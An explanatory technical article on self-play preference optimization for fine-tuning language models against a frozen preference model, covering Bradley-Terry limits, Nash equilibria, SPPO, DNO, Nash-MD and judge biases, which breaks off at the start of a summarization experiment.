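# Self-play preference optimization against a fixed preference model

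## Self-play as a game judged by a fixed preference model

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. A second model, called the judge, compares them two at a time, and training makes the winning answers more likely. The judge stays frozen so that the standard of comparison does not change during the run. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Researchers describe the procedure as a game between two players who each submit an answer, and the aim is to find a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

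### Training on a single score

These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers see two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The usual pipeline then assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference in score:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

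This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952; Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. A lead of log 2 means winning two comparisons in three, and a lead of log 9 means winning nine in ten. Developers fit a network, the reward model, to the labels, and then train the policy π to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, here the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the answers in its training data, and an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

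Their own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a policy's probabilities, set against the reference, reveal the reward for which that policy is optimal (up to a constant for each prompt). Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression for r into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels, because both answers share a prompt, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

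loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest gradients on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. The loss still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which enters through the σ.

### When no score fits

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example in which that assumption breaks. Three people score three answers, and each person's scores are perfectly consistent:

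| Person | y1 | y2 | y3 | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y3, y1, y2 |
| z2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y2, y3, y1 |
| z3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y1, y2, y3 |

When one of the three is picked at random to give a preference, y1 beats y2 with probability 2/3 (z1 and z3 prefer it), y2 beats y3 with probability 2/3 (z2 and z3), and y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3 (z1 and z2). To represent these preferences, a reward function would need r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1), which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair and doesn't capture the cycle.

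A tie like that is also fragile. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences again form a cycle. If one type is rarer by a tiny amount ε, the reward-maximizing policy answers y1 every time; if that type is more common by ε, it answers y2 every time. The game-theoretic solution barely changes, giving y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε.

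*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority preferences among a set of answers if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that if three or more labelers each draw a ranking at random from a Luce model, in which answers with a higher weight tend to come earlier, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This result is only weak evidence that cycles matter, because one cycle among thousands of possible answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if it involves only answers that no sensible policy would give. The theorem also does not measure how much quality a reward model loses by ignoring the cycle.

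A second, less familiar argument for working with win probabilities doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues take three answers whose preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and require the policy to give the first answer twice as often as the second. Under that restriction, mixing the first two answers gives the highest average score, yet always giving the third answer beats that mixture more often than not. The restriction is an extreme version of what a KL penalty does, so maximizing average score and maximizing win probability can favor different policies in ordinary training. The margin in this example is tiny, though, since the third answer wins only 50 of every 99 comparisons against the mixture.

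### The game and its equilibrium

The alternative is to use the pairwise probabilities directly. A general preference P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1. Averaging over prompts and over the answers that two policies give yields P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of π against π′. Player one picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while player two picks π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add up to one, so this is called a constant-sum game. For a single prompt, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the pairwise probabilities as a matrix P. The requirement is then that P + Pᵀ is a matrix of ones, and the win rate of policy π₁ against policy π₂ is π₁ᵀPπ₂.

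A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Older papers call it the von Neumann winner or the minimax winner. In the three-person example, a policy that always answers y1 loses two times in three to one that always answers y3, and policies that always answer y2 or y3 also lose two times in three to one of the other answers. A policy that picks each answer with probability 1/3 avoids this. Against y1, it ties when it picks y1, wins one time in three with y2, and wins two times in three with y3, so its win rate is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2. Its win rate is also 1/2 against y2 and y3, and therefore against any mix of the three.

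Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium puts all its probability on one answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. If there is no such answer and there are no ties, the equilibrium spreads its probability over at least three answers. They see this as good for minority views, which a reward-maximizing policy tends to erase. However, three answers can still leave out most of a population.

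The duality gap measures the distance from equilibrium:

gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Because the two win rates add up to one, the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. Always answering y1 has a gap of 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. Nobody can search over all opponents of a real language model, so any rival that a developer trains gives only a lower bound on the gap. A policy that doesn't lose to the few rivals tried may still lose to another.

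Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training one model is enough to solve the two-player game. If both players start from the same policy and use the same learning rule, each faces an identical opponent, and since P(y ≻ y′) is one minus P(y′ ≻ y), each receives the same feedback. They therefore make the same update and stay identical in every round. Dropping the redundant second copy saves memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

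The argument requires the two probabilities to sum to one, which is not guaranteed when a language model is prompted to compare answers. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Averaging the verdicts from both orders makes the probabilities sum to one.

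### The loop and the shared update

In the version by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, known as SPPO, one iteration t runs as follows:

1. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current policy πₜ.
2. Have the frozen judge compare the answers in pairs, and average the results into a win rate for each answer. Comparing every answer with every other takes on the order of K² calls to the judge.
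3. Update the policy so that answers with high win rates become more probable.
4. Make the result the new current policy, sample fresh answers and repeat.

Other methods vary the details, such as where the competing answers come from, but most of them aim at the same idealized update in step 3:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the answer's win rate against the current policy, and η is the step size. The update multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its win rate, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Only differences in win rate matter, because rescaling cancels any bonus common to all answers. An answer to which the policy gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its win rate.

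In the earlier three-person game, suppose the policy gives y1 a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The win rates are then 0.50 for y1, 0.43 for y2 and 0.57 for y3. With η = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.599, 0.187 and 0.214. The answer that beats the current favorite, y3, gains probability, mostly from y2. If y3 became common, y2 would start to gain in turn. The policy may therefore circle the equilibrium without settling on it, so convergence has to be proved separately.

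The update has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the win rate in place of the reward and the previous policy in place of the fixed reference. Equivalently, each iteration maximizes the win rate against the current policy minus a KL penalty for moving away from it, with β = 1/η. *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses exp(win rate/η) instead, so a large η in its formulas means a small step.

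The update can't be computed exactly for a language model because the rescaling constant sums over every possible text. SPPO fits each sampled answer's probability to a target, while DNO compares answers in pairs so that the constant cancels. Nash-MD also replaces the current policy, both as the starting point of the update and as the opponent, with a blend of that policy and the reference.

### Where the methods came from

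The equilibrium idea reached machine learning well before chat models. In the dueling-bandits problem, which Yue and colleagues formulated in 2009, a learner picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. In web search, a typical use, the system shows a mix of two rankings and records what the user clicks. Most early algorithms assumed that a single action beats all others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped that assumption and proposed the von Neumann winner, which always exists if the learner may randomize. They also argued against choosing the action with the most victories, because adding copies of an existing action can change which action that is.

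Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models in December 2023, calling the approach Nash learning from human feedback, and tested it on text summarization. In January 2024, Swamy and colleagues presented the single-player argument and an algorithm called SPO, which they tested on simulated control tasks. DNO and SPPO, both from 2024, turned the exponential update into losses practical for fine-tuning chat models. SPPO and SPO are separate methods despite their similar names.

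Later work has mostly extended this family of methods rather than replaced it. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) list successors including INPO, MPO and RSPO, and contribute what they believe is the first published independent re-implementation of practical DNO. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image-generating diffusion models and cites a multiplayer version. Dropping Bradley-Terry still involves the basic tradeoff that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes. It allows more kinds of preference, but it replaces RLHF's plain optimization with a min-max problem.

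### The benchmarks

Papers in this line mostly report results from three automatic benchmarks. In each of them a separate model, the evaluator, scores the finished policy.

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The raw win rate is the average probability that the policy's answer is better. The length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates what the raw win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of equal length. To compute it, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. Asking the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its LC win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction does not adjust for other aspects of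 style.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories. A strong model such as GPT-4 grades the answers singly or compares them in pairs. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. An evaluator compares each answer with one from a strong baseline, showing the pair in both orders.

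The three benchmarks differ a good deal in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues measured the share of pairs among 20 leading models of April 2024 that each benchmark separated with confidence, and found 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 83.2% for LC AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard-Auto is their own benchmark, but the gap to MT-Bench is wide enough that a small MT-Bench difference between two checkpoints of one run deserves little weight.

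## Choosing the preference model and keeping it fixed

The preference model's outputs are the payoffs of the game, so the choice of model determines which policy is an equilibrium. A better training algorithm can't make up for a bad preference model, because it only brings the policy closer to the equilibrium that the bad model defines. Developers have used small models trained to compare two answers, large general-purpose models prompted with a scoring rubric and, more recently, models that convert each answer into a vector and compute preferences from those vectors.

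### Trained pairwise judges

Munos and colleagues built their preference model from T5X-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its input is a text, two candidate summaries and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better one. They take the model's last logit (raw output value) for one arbitrarily chosen token, rather than having it generate the digit, and pass this logit through σ to get a number between 0 and 1. Training on 92,820 human comparisons moves this number toward the probability that a person prefers the first summary.

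They also trained a reward model of the same size on the same data, which scores one summary at a time. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, the pairwise model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time at its peak, and the reward model about 76%. Increasing the pairwise model from 3 to 11 billion parameters helped only slightly. Wu and colleagues cite this comparison as a reason to predict preferences directly, but a two-point gap on one summarization dataset is weak evidence.

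Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for self-play, because it records only whether the judge's output falls on the right side of 1/2, while the update uses the probability itself. A judge that outputs 0.95 where people split 60 to 40 counts as accurate on that pair but gives the winner far too large a payoff.

SPPO uses PairRM as its preference model. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, while the policies trained with it have 7 or 8 billion. It reads the prompt and two answers together and outputs a relative score s(y, y′; x), which becomes a probability through P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(s(y, y′; x)). Wu and colleagues chose it to balance accuracy and speed, following Snorkel, whose earlier model they wanted to compare against. They report that it performs about as well on pairwise-judgment benchmarks as UltraRM-13B, a reward model some thirty times larger. However, PairRM favors long answers.

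### Prompting a large model with a rubric

For the practical version of DNO, Rosset and colleagues trained no judge at all. They sent GPT-4-Turbo each prompt with six candidate answers, five from the policy and one gold response that GPT-4-Turbo had written earlier, and asked it to score every candidate out of 6. The points add up as follows:

1. The text has the form of an answer.
2. It is relevant to the question.
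3. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
4. It answers nearly all of the question correctly.
5. It is entirely correct, well organized and focused.
6. It is also concise and reflects expert knowledge.

GPT-4-Turbo scores the candidate answers and writes a justification of up to 100 words for each score. One answer beats another if its score is higher by a set margin. Rosset and colleagues call this a "best-effort general preference model" because GPT-4-Turbo scores the candidates side by side. It outputs no probabilities, so each training pair records only which answer won.

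Rosset and colleagues had no figure for how often these scores agree with human labels. They argue that a stronger judge should produce a stronger policy, and point out that their 7B DNO model beat the 70B Self-Rewarding Language Model, which had judged its own answers, on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a raw win rate of 24.97% against 20.44%. That comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, since the two projects also used different starting models and only DNO trained on GPT-4-Turbo's answers.

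### Judges that read each answer once

PairRM has to read every pair. The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, reads each answer once and turns it into a vector v. The preference score for two answers is

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′), with Wᵀ = −W

and σ(s) gives the probability. The condition on W means that swapping the answers flips the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

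Two-dimensional vectors can produce a cycle. If the vectors have length one and W is a quarter turn, the score is the sine of the angle between them. Three answers at 0°, 120° and 240° then form a cycle in which each beats one of the others with a score of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. No fourth answer can beat all three. The three vectors sum to zero, so its scores against them also sum to zero and can't all be positive.

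Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a general version of this limit: whatever the number of dimensions, some cycle leaves GPM no room for an answer that beats every member. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward to the score:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

A high enough r lets one answer beat the whole cycle while the cycle stays intact. They trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

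| Judge | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, 2 dimensions plus reward | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, 4 dimensions plus reward | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Guessing among four answers gives about 25%, so these figures aren't comparable with the 78% for summaries, where guessing gives 50%. Moving to the larger base model adds about 14 points, while replacing a Bradley-Terry reward with the best general preference model adds less than two points. That smaller gain is uncertain, because when Huang and colleagues removed a normalization step from the larger HRC on Llama, accuracy rose to 71.25%, above every full model in the table.

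The judges' scores varied widely by kind of prompt, which the averages don't show. Every judge scored between 32% and 37% on precise instruction following, while the Llama judges scored about 92% on safety. A developer whose prompts contain many exact constraints should therefore test a judge on those prompts before trusting its average.

A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better policy. With HRC and a modified form of SPPO, Huang and colleagues reached 46.8% on Arena-Hard using the Gemma judge but at most 45.5% using the Llama judge, even though the Llama judge was 13 points more accurate on RewardBench 2.

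### The cost of comparisons

Five answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 distinct pairs. SPPO uses about 20,000 prompts per iteration, so judging every pair once takes 200,000 comparisons, and three iterations take 600,000. The kind of judge changes this number a good deal:

| Judge | Calls per prompt | Calls for 20,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise, one order | 10 | 200,000 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 20 | 400,000 |
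| GPM or HRC | 5 | 100,000 |
| Rubric, all answers together | 1 | 20,000 |

The number of pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of answers. This hardly matters for PairRM at five answers, because each call to this 0.4B model takes little compute, but 16 answers would give 120 pairs per prompt. Nash-MD avoids this growth by comparing just one answer from the policy with one from its opponent.

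With a commercial model as judge, annotation can become the largest expense. In the scaled-up DNO experiment, each iteration covered about 100,000 prompts and sent roughly 450 million tokens to GPT-4, which returned about 60 million. Rosset and colleagues put the annotation cost at about $34,000 per iteration, or 34 cents a prompt. Sampling the answers cost about $6,000 per iteration, and training cost less than that. Over six iterations, annotation would cost roughly $200,000 at the prices of the time. Separate pairwise calls would have cost much more, because each of the six candidate answers belongs to five pairs. GPT-4 would have had to read every answer five times, or ten times to cover both orders.

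### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first, as GPT-4's often did in the test by Zheng and colleagues. Suppose the judge gives y a 0.7 chance of winning when y comes first, and y′ a 0.6 chance when y′ comes first. These probabilities sum to 1.3, but the game requires them to sum to 1. The judge's two estimates for y are 0.7 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which average to 0.55, a much weaker preference than 0.7.

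Running both orders doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random for each pair takes only one call and removes the bias on average, but it leaves each verdict noisier. Reward models, GPM and HRC don't need either precaution, because swapping the answers only flips the sign of their score.

A rubric call with six candidates has 720 possible orders, far too many to average over. Shuffling the candidates for every prompt at least varies the gold response's position, so position bias doesn't systematically help or hurt it.

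### Do the judges express general preferences?

The game-theoretic argument is most useful when preferences form cycles, so it matters whether the judge can represent cycles. Rubric scores from a single call can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked. Practical DNO scores all the candidates for a prompt in one call, so it trains on rankings, even though its theory covers general preferences. Cycles could appear only across separate calls.

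PairRM can produce cyclic preferences. Wu and colleagues argue that it models general preferences because its relative scores need not add up, meaning that s(y₁, y₂) + s(y₂, y₃) can differ from s(y₁, y₃). Such scores violate the Bradley-Terry model, but they don't necessarily form a cycle. For example, if the three scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, they don't add up, but they still rank y₁ above y₂ and y₂ above y₃. How often PairRM produces cycles on a policy's answers has to be measured.

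*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures non-transitivity in two ways. The simpler measure is the percentage of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers are non-transitive. It ignores the size of the violation. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, giving A a 49% chance against C counts the same as giving it no chance. The second, softer measure therefore records how far the probabilities deviate from transitivity.

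Prompted language models do have intransitive preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) describes significant intransitivity even in GPT-4 and notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited improvement. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), language models' pairwise preferences are frequently intransitive, and earlier work found this more often when the items were close in quality. Self-play creates this situation because the judge compares several answers from the same policy.

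Cycles between similar answers may be noise. A judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. An observed cycle rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. SPPO's ten comparisons per prompt already cover ten triples, so a developer can count cycles without further queries. The developer can then repeat the comparisons with the two answers in the opposite order to see which cycles remain.

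*ELSPR* treats preference cycles as defects and filters them out of evaluators' training data, whereas the self-play papers treat them as part of human preference that a reward model wrongly discards. The right choice depends on whether people have the same cycles, and the evidence on people is less direct. Munos and colleagues cite a debate going back to Tversky in 1969 over whether individuals have intransitive preferences, but don't say how common they are. Their three-person example doesn't depend on that debate, because each person is consistent and the cycle appears only when their preferences are combined. A judge's cycles are evidence of the same effect only if they match disagreements among human labelers.

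### The case for freezing the judge

A fixed judge defines a single game with one set of payoffs. The proof for SPPO, like most others in this literature, concerns such a game, and duality gaps measured in different iterations can be compared directly. Freezing the judge also makes runs comparable. Wu and colleagues could test SPPO against iterative DPO with the same PairRM, so the judge could not explain a difference in results. Freezing also saves the cost of collecting new labels and retraining the judge between iterations.

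Fixing the preference model fixes the game's payoffs, but they still have to be learned. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that most analyses assume the payoffs are both fixed and known, whereas a real run learns them only for the pairs of answers it submits for comparison. The current policy usually supplies those pairs, so the preference model may never compare strong answers that the policy rarely gives.

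The main drawback of keeping the preference model fixed is that its mistakes persist. Rosset and colleagues warn that annotation errors carry over into later iterations, and that the only remedy is to go back to the iteration that introduced them. A preference model that changes during training can improve. They report that the Self-Rewarding model's agreement with human labels rose from 65% to 80% during training. But a preference model that changes along with the policy no longer provides an independent standard for judging it.

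Huang and colleagues object to freezing for another reason. They argue that a static judge limits how well the policy can explore the different parts of a preference, so their method, DSPPO, changes the balance between HRC's reward and its cyclic part on a fixed schedule:

sₜ = (1 + λ/√t) · (reward part) + (1 − λ/√t) · (cyclic part)

With λ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, the first iteration ignores the cyclic part and the third gives it a weight of only 0.42. The schedule changes this weight, but the network stays frozen. With the Gemma judge, the schedule raised the best LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.75 points over ordinary SPPO. With the Llama judge, ordinary SPPO did better on MT-Bench in the second iteration, scoring 8.42 against 8.14. These results are weak evidence against keeping the judge fixed. They also give little support for modeling cyclic preferences, because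 the gain came from a schedule that reduced their weight.

Freezing a rubric judge's weights may not be enough to fix the payoffs, because an answer's score can depend on the other answers in the call. In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the gold responses before training began, but their average score fell from 4.99 to 4.62 and then 4.59 over three rounds of annotation, while the policy's average rose from 3.46 to 5.25. Rosset and colleagues don't know whether this is harmless. Each round used new prompts, which could account for some of the drop. But a restricted variant of DNO appears to use the same prompts as the main run, and its gold responses averaged 4.77 and 4.87 in the second and third rounds. If the prompts match, the most likely explanation is that the accompanying answers changed the scores. A developer who uses a hosted model should therefore fix the model version, the rubric, the number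 of candidates and how they are ordered.

### Accuracy as the policy changes

A frozen judge has to compare answers from policies that didn't exist when it was trained. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise model should cope with this better than a reward model. Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to pairs of answers from a policy π, with unlimited data. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

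Σ π(y′) P(y ≻ y′) = Σ π(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)), summing over y′

The left side is y's win rate against π, and the right side grows with r(y), so the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat π. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof of a similar result for uniformly drawn pairs, where the ranking follows each option's average probability of winning (its Borda count).

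A different π can therefore produce a different ranking, even when the people and their preferences stay the same. In the three-person example, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1. If the policy gives y1 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the resulting reward model ranks y3 first. If y2 is the 60% answer instead, y1 comes first. The ranking depends on π because no single score fits the preferences. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the true rewards satisfy the equation for every π that covers all the answers.

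A pairwise model has a separate target for each pair. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's output for (x, y, y′) equals the share of people who prefer y to y′. Showing the model that pair more often gives the pair more weight in the loss but doesn't change its target. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result is the same whichever policies wrote the answers, provided they sometimes write those answers. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep a preference model from one iteration to the next but must completely relearn a reward model. They expected developers to keep adding new comparisons to the preference model, which is looser than strictly freezing it.

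They also acknowledge that with finite data or an imperfect model, accuracy depends on how many training comparisons lie near the answers being compared. Self-play moves the policy away from the answers in the training data by design, which is one reason to add a KL penalty. The argument therefore removes one source of dependence on the data, but not this one, which matters most when the preference model is fixed.

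Direct tests on later answers are scarce. In the nearest one, Munos and colleagues compared fully trained policies using two different models as judges. Under their T5X-XL judge, with the KL penalty included in the score, self-play beat an RLHF policy 74% to 26%. Under PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model used in place of human raters, self-play was slightly behind, at 49%. Sampling error is about three points at most, so it can't explain the gap, though the KL term may explain part of it. Because no people labeled these summaries, the comparison also can't show how often either judge was wrong.

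Measuring the error rate requires human labels on fresh pairs from each iteration. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about four points, small enough to detect a large decline between the first iteration and the last.

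## Nash-MD: training against a blend with the starting model

A fixed preference model is most reliable on answers that resemble its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore change the game so that each player loses points for moving away from the starting model. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, also makes the policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that penalize each step for moving too far.

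### The regularized game

In the new game, a policy π facing an opponent π′ receives

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model and τ sets the size of the penalty, as β did in the RLHF objective. Each player's payoff is reduced by the penalty for its own drift from π_ref and increased by the opponent's penalty, so the two payoffs still add up to one. An equilibrium policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every rival, but because that payoff includes the penalties, a rival that drifts far enough may still win most of the actual comparisons.

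The original game can have many equilibria. For example, if the judge is indifferent between two answers, every mix of them is an equilibrium. With the KL penalty, there is exactly one. A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent is linear in its probabilities, and the penalty is strictly convex, so each opponent has a single best response. If π₁ and π₂ were both equilibria, each would score at least 1/2 against the other, and since the scores add up to one, each would score exactly 1/2. No policy can score more than 1/2 against π₂, and π₂ also scores 1/2 against itself, so both policies would be best responses to π₂ and must therefore be the same.

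The equilibrium satisfies

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π\* | x) / τ)

This is the RLHF solution with the win rate against π\* in place of the reward. Because π\* appears on both sides, the formula describes the equilibrium but doesn't provide a way to compute it. It also shows how weak a small penalty is. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments below, a ten-point advantage in win rate multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 270,000.

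### The three steps

Nash-MD repeats the following update, where πₜ is the current policy and η the step size:

1. Form the blend mₜ(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y | x)^(ητ). This is a geometric mixture, meaning a weighted average of log-probabilities.
2. Compute each answer's win rate against the blend, P(y ≻ mₜ | x).
3. Set πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ mₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mₜ | x)).

Suppose the policy in the earlier three-answer cycle has probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the starting model gives each answer 1/3, η = 1 and τ = 0.5. The blend is then 0.464, 0.268 and 0.268. The answers win 50%, 47% and 53% of the time against this blend, and the new policy is 0.464, 0.259 and 0.277. The ordinary self-play update left y1 at 0.599, so nearly all of the further drop in y1 comes from the blending. It moves the policy straight toward the equilibrium here because the starting model is the equilibrium.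 A different starting model would pull the policy elsewhere.

Standard mirror descent on the regularized game starts from the same blend but measures win rates against the current policy. Nash-MD uses the blend as the opponent too, which lets Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches the equilibrium, with a bound that doesn't depend on the probability of the starting model's least likely answer. It also needs less memory than fictitious play, an older method that trains against a mixture of all past policies, because it keeps only the current policy and the starting model.

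### Nash-MD-PG, the practical version

Nobody can run these steps exactly on a language model, for the same reason as with the ordinary self-play update, so Nash-MD-PG replaces them with a policy gradient. It samples an answer y from the current policy and an answer y′ from the blend, asks the judge for P(y ≻ y′ | x), and moves the policy's weights θ in the direction

∇ log π_θ(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

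The gradient in front points toward weights that make y more likely. The bracket's size determines how far the weights move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The update directly changes only y's probability, since the other answer is used only as y's opponent in the comparison.

Without the 1/2, the judge's term would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including one with only a 10% chance of winning. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, but it makes individual gradients less noisy. The constant is 1/2 because that is an answer's win probability against itself, so Nash-MD doesn't need the separate baseline network that many reinforcement-learning methods train.

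The last term is the KL penalty. With τ = 0.008, an answer that is certain to win keeps gaining probability until the log-ratio reaches 0.5/0.008 = 62.5. In a 50-token summary, the policy can make each token about 3.5 times as likely as the starting model did, on average, before the penalty outweighs the win.

Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves a whole maximization problem. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that taking several steps before refreshing the opponent would be more faithful. They also separate the weight on the starting model from η and τ, and call it β:

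log m(y | x) = (1 − β) · log π_θ(y | x) + β · log π_ref(y | x) + constant

Sampling a whole answer from this blend is impractical, so Nash-MD generates the opponent's answer one token at a time. At each position, it runs both models, averages their logits with weights 1 − β and β, and samples from the result.

The token-by-token shortcut yields a different distribution from the true blend. Suppose both models choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, they agree about the second token. After B, the policy picks C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the starting model does the reverse. With β = 1/2, the true blend starts with A 62.5% of the time, because a geometric mixture takes probability away from answers on which the models disagree. The token-by-token version starts with A only 50% of the time, because it mixes the first-token probabilities without accounting for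 the disagreement after B. Munos and colleagues left measuring the size of this error in real models to future work.

### Choosing the opponent

At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, so the method is pure self-play, which may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. At β = 1 the opponent is always the starting model, and the policy learns a best response to it, but that policy may lose badly to a different opponent.

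Even between the extremes, a constant β changes where training converges. In the convergence proof, the weight on the starting model shrinks toward zero, but Nash-MD-PG keeps it fixed. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that the blend, rather than the policy itself, then reaches the equilibrium of a game with the larger penalty τ/(1 − β). For τ = 0.008, this penalty is 0.0091 at β = 0.125 and 0.016 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore changes little, but a large one produces a policy that isn't the equilibrium of either game. Lowering β during training would match the theory better, and Munos and colleagues propose it as a next step.

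The other variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the opponent. At β = 0.999, this average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. The idea comes from fictitious play, but averaging networks' weights isn't the same as averaging their answers, so the opponent only approximates a mixture of past policies. The published formula instead averages the current weights with the initial ones. This is probably a mistake, since at β = 0.999 the opponent would barely differ from the starting model.

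### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summarization. Every run started from the same T5X-L model, which has 770 million parameters and was fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and lasted 10,000 steps. The judge was the T5X-XL preference model described earlier. They tried τ values of 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02 and used 0.008 for all the game-based methods. The RLHF baseline used the matching reward model and its own penalty of 0.05.

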